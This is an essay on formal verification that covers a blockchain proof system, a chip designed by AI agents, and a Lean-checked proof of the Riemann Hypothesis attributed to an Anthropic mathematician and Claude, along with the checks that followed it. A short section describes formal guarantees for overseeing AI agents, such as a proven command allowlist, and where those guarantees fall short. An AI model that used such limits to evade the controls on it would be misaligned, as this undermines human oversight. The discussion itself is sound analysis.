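Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, state many of their assumptions in the theorem itself. The company StarkWare lets someone run a program and post a short cryptographic certificate on a blockchain, so that others can confirm the result with little computation. The certificate is evidence that there are tables of numbers satisfying certain polynomial equations. For instance, the equations x₂ = x₁² and x₃ = x₂² make x₃ the fourth power of x₁. Roughly, the Lean theorem is that if suitable tables exist, the program has a complete run from the agreed starting state to the agreed final state.

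The equations were too numerous and unstructured to reason about directly, so Avigad and colleagues translated the code that generates them into Lean and proved that the translated code produces equations with the right properties. They left out some of the bookkeeping, such as the code that gathers messages from all the components. The theorem assumes that this bookkeeping is correct, that certain columns contain no repeated addresses, that a random number used by the protocol is not one of a few bad values, and that two particular numbers are prime.

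A reader can see all this in the theorem, though not in an axiom audit, which doesn't list hypotheses. But the theorem can't establish that the Lean translation matches the code StarkWare runs. The translation deliberately differs in one place, where it merges several specialised range checks into one. The theorem also covers only one step in a longer process, so users still have to trust that the original program expresses the claim they care about, that the compiler preserves its meaning, and that the cryptography works.

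Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports a longer chain of checks that uses different tools for different steps. In five weeks, one researcher directed five AI agents that produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a processor design. Lean checks the step from the specification to the pieces of the design that Lean generates. The later steps rely on Yosys, a tool that uses a SAT solver to search for an input on which two versions of a circuit give different outputs. Yosys confirms that the hardware code matches what Lean generated, and that the final network of logic gates matches the hardware code. Hickey says that Lean could not do this because nobody had published a general way to import hardware code into it.

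In the design submitted on 10 August, Lean generated only 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, and the AI agents wrote the code for the other 614 directly. An equivalence check would not catch a mistake in that code. There is no physical chip to test yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027. Hickey also claims that the Lean kernel made it structurally impossible to record an incorrect proof. This is too confident, because the project ran through July 2026, when the kernel accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

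Both projects are unusually open about their limits. S-two's assumptions are more precise because most are formal hypotheses that someone could later prove. The chip's lower links depend on more software, but Yosys examines the files used in manufacturing, while a person has to judge whether StarkWare's code matches its Lean translation.

### Proofs about AI systems

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes formal methods as a way to oversee AI agents. The easiest theorems of this kind don't describe the AI model. For example, we can prove that a small program between an agent and a computer passes on only commands from an approved list, whatever text the agent produces. This doesn't show that the approved commands are harmless, which would take an accurate model of what they do. OpenAI lacked such a model for its package component in July.

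A theorem about the AI model's own behavior needs a formal description of the neural network, of the inputs it will receive, and of what counts as acceptable output. Nobody has a definition of "honest" that Lean could use. A proof may also treat the network's weights as real numbers, for which (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 1, but in the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic the answer is 0. A theorem about this idealised network applies to the running one only if rounding errors cannot change the result.

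Evidence that a description matches the running system has to come from outside the proof. One method is to give both the same inputs and compare the results. A small project on Reservoir, Lean's package index, does this for formulas about how a neural network's output changes with its parameters. It lists discrepancies from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, and the comparison also exposed a bug in the code that sets the network's initial parameters.

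Such a comparison is useful only if the description includes the places where the code can go wrong. The company Runtime Verification rewrote part of an operating system in Rust and fuzzed the old and new versions side by side. The original had a known bug: one pass over the data counted how much memory to reserve, and a later pass wrote more than that. The engineers kept both passes in the new version. If they had given the code plenty of memory instead, they would have been proving the absence of a bug that could no longer occur.

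Checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs also helps. In the discussion of lean-zip, ajaystream suggested that verification tools should generate such checks automatically. For lean-zip's archive reader, a single check comparing the size in the header with the file's size would have blocked both attacks that Claude found.

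## The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean

A theorem of pure mathematics doesn't have to match a running program, so trust in a checked proof of it depends only on the formal statement, the logic and the checkers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. People publicly examined the statement, logic and checkers within about two days.

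The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … where that sum converges, extended to all complex numbers s except 1. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every s at which the function is 0 has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, puts the library at about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. It starts from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, using polynomials that vanish to a high order at many points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to "vanishing to a high order", and Alpöge credits Claude with finding a substitute, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. According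 to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. (A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰, for example, is either 0 or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size.)

Nobody had a proof that people could read. Mint quotes Alpöge's admission that he was announcing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He also wrote that a prose version drafted with Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later he said this had been a joke and apologised for the reactions it had provoked.

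### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof generated by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

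The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), addresses all four. The communities certify that both the theorem's statement and its proof are correct, and declare "full confidence" in the result. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement.

Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis instead of writing his own. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2 unless the zero is 1 or equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Since Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the numbers −2(n + 1) are exactly the trivial zeros. Ordinary mathematics leaves the zeta function undefined at 1, but in Lean it must have some value there, just as 1/0 must. Excluding 1 ensures that this arbitrary value can't affect the hypothesis.

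Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition, and it had also been put to some practical use. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the formal statement to Mathlib. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. The proof relies on Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function, so a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have obstructed it.

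**Compilation.** By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the library without errors, and all had obtained the same export file, which contains the complete formal proof without the source code. Maier reports that a later build in a sandbox with no network access also produced the same file.

The communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche. Both confirmed that the theorem's statement is exactly Mathlib's.

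**The kernel.** Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did several independently written checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, the two checkers with soundness proofs. The checkers worked from the export, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with them.

### Sutherland's figures

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives most of the results below as they stood on the evening of 20 November. The last three rows include updates to 22 November.

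| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC on 20 November |
| Replaying every module in Lean's kernel | All accepted | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda on the export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean on the compiled modules | All accepted | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |
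| con-ron on the export | Accepted | Not reported |
| Lean's own kernels on the export | No verdict yet | Still running on 22 November |
| Complete run of comparator | Statement and axioms passed, kernel stages unfinished | Still running on 22 November |

The axiom audit found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. These theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four that state the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions. So the proof contains no `sorry` and no compiled calculation that Lean's kernel does not check. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function.

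Some checks needed a second attempt. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's usual step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche supported that type, and Maier reports that con-ron had accepted the proof by 22 November.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an AI system from the company that made Claude helped to test Claude's proof. Relying on his word alone would therefore be a problem, but he published the files and logs, and other people repeated the checks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, found no errors.

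### The unfinished runs

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. But the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that, in Sutherland's update of 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the export. Lean's kernel had already accepted every compiled module, which may be what the communities meant. Unless someone else had finished a run on the export, they claimed slightly more than the evidence supported.

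The missing run mattered because Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, and the three soundness bugs that OpenAI reported in September were fixed only in version 4.34.0. Unless the developers had also added the fixes to the older version, the kernel that replayed the modules still had three known ways to prove `False`. Comparator, which Sutherland ran with Lean 4.36.0, would use a repaired kernel. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for its result.

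Maier adds that some of the code uses tactics that skip the usual checks in Lean's frontend. This is legitimate, but it removes a safeguard that would have caught the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The independent checkers therefore mattered a good deal, especially con-leche, whose soundness theorem does not depend on the official kernel having no bugs.

### A proof 200 times shorter

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions of the proof, with Claude writing the code. The readable version has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000.

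Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that they could remove at most about 8% of it as unused code, and that the reduced version never compiled. They also found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the library. Most of the rest develops established theories that Mathlib lacked. Sernau expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then folded it back into definitions. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between modules had hidden, though some parts still needed new arguments.

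Both versions prove the same five theorems from the same three axioms. Sernau's team reports that they passed nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and comparator, in a version newer than the September fixes. Rubinstein finished his own checks of the compact version on 26 November, and Sutherland also got favourable results. Since the theorems are the same, it no longer matters much whether the old runs on the 17-million-line version finished.

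The rewriting is also modest evidence that the original did not exploit a bug. A proof of `False` proves everything, so if the library had contained one, the shortest proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have been that proof plus one line. Claude was looking for a short proof and still needed 76,000 lines. But the new versions descend from the old one, so they are not independent discoveries.

By the end of November, critics had raised some points about terminology and technical details, but Root.cz knew of no documented error that would refute the proof. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to a larger family of zeta functions. This result has a different status because its Lean proof adds three axioms that stand for published theorems. An independent check confirmed that there were exactly three, but someone still has to check that they match those theorems.

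### What a constructive mathematician may conclude

The proof depends on Classical.choice, so a constructivist can't accept it as it stands. Most of Mathlib's theorems depend on the same axiom, so the dependence is weak evidence that the argument needs it.

The easiest part of the result to recover is a statement about whole numbers. Besides Lagarias's inequality, there is a similar one that the French mathematician Guy Robin published in 1984. He proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n > 5040,

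σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where σ(n) is again the sum of the divisors of n, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the left-hand side is 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalisation, yields Robin's inequality in Lean, and that the combined result has passed a complete run of comparator.

Robin's inequality becomes a Π₁ statement, like Lagarias's, if "<" is replaced with "≤". A constructivist who believes that Lean's theory is consistent can therefore accept this weaker version, even though the proof is classical. The strict inequality doesn't follow in the same way, because no finite calculation could show that the two sides were equal. But the weaker version is enough to imply the Riemann hypothesis, since Robin also showed that some n would violate it if the hypothesis were false.

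Belief in Lean's consistency needs its own justification. Carneiro's consistency proof assumes inaccessible cardinals, which few constructivists would accept. Unless they believe Lean is consistent, they have only a conditional theorem, that the weaker inequality holds if Lean is consistent. They could try to make the classical proof constructive by Friedman's methods, but somebody would have to extend his result on set theory to inaccessible cardinals or show that the classical proof doesn't need them. Even then, the new proof would be in a constructive set theory far stronger than anything Bishop used.

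A constructivist also needs a constructive proof of the half of Robin's theorem that leads from the inequality back to the zeros of the zeta function. The hypothesis doesn't require a witness, and constructivists accept that two real numbers are equal once they have shown that the numbers cannot differ. The proof may therefore suppose that a zero lies off the line and derive a contradiction.

Theorems that use the hypothesis to find something need a closer look. One concerns the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions. Each has a class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in it, and Gauss conjectured that only finitely many of these systems share any given class number. Erich Hecke deduced this from the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn deduced it from the assumption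 that this hypothesis is false. Excluded middle combines the two results into a proof, as it does with the two cases in the proof about √2^√2. Only Hecke's case gives a computable limit on how far to search for all the systems with a given class number.

Alpöge's library settles which case holds, so Hecke's limit is available. Dorian Goldfeld, Benedict Gross and Don Zagier had obtained a much weaker limit by 1986 without the hypothesis. A constructivist who trusts Lean's consistency can also use Hecke's limit, because class numbers are computable and a calculation would reveal any violation. If a theorem deduced from the hypothesis claims only that some number exists, with no limit on the search and no finite test for success, consistency does not help to find that number, and someone has to look for a method in the proof.

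### Certified but not digested

Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how far people had "digested" them. According to Torres's summary, he put a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity first, a readable but incomplete proof about Navier–Stokes second, and the proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which existed only in Lean, last. A ranking based on formal checking alone would have put the Riemann proof much higher.

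Some mathematicians were angry about the missing explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not answer "why?", but neither remark is an objection to the theorem.

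People have since begun to write the explanation. Rubinstein, with help from several AI systems, produced a 265-page account that still lacks readable proofs of some intermediate results. Root.cz mentions two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which also relied heavily on AI and have not had a full independent review by people. Lean has not checked any of these texts, and a written argument can be wrong at a point where the formal one is correct, as with OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes.

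According to Techno-Science, the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar prize also require that a solution appear in an eligible publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved", as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted. Two years seems a reasonable time to find out what the proof contributes to mathematics, though it may be unnecessary for finding out whether the theorem is true.

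The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second claimed proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. The draft was unfinished, so these reports don't show that Masullo's approach fails. But readers could follow the argument well enough to dispute particular steps, whereas at first they could do little with Alpöge's library except run the checkers, which found no errors.

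### What would have to be wrong

*Understanding AI* claims that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. But even if the programs worked correctly, the proof could be wrong because of an error in the definition or a flaw in the logic.

If the Riemann Hypothesis is false, one possibility is that Mathlib's definition doesn't express it. The formal statement is short, but it depends on the definition of the zeta function, which in turn depends on limits, integrals and complex numbers. The experts who read these definitions, and the people who used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem and Robin's inequality, would have to have missed an error.

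Another possibility is that Lean's theory is inconsistent. Because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ statement, only an inconsistent theory could prove it if it were false. The nonexistence of inaccessible cardinals, for instance, would not be enough, as long as assuming them led to no contradiction.

Otherwise, every checker must have accepted an invalid proof. A fault in the program that writes the export file could not explain this by itself, because Lean's kernel and lean4lean worked from the compiled modules. Con-leche could be wrong only if there were also a mistake in its soundness proof or in something that proof takes for granted, such as the compiler or the hardware. The checkers would also have to have wrongly accepted the shorter versions. Sutherland, whom Maier quotes, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

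A failure of this kind would leave the hypothesis unproved again, but it would not show that the hypothesis is false. Most mathematicians had believed it for decades without a proof.
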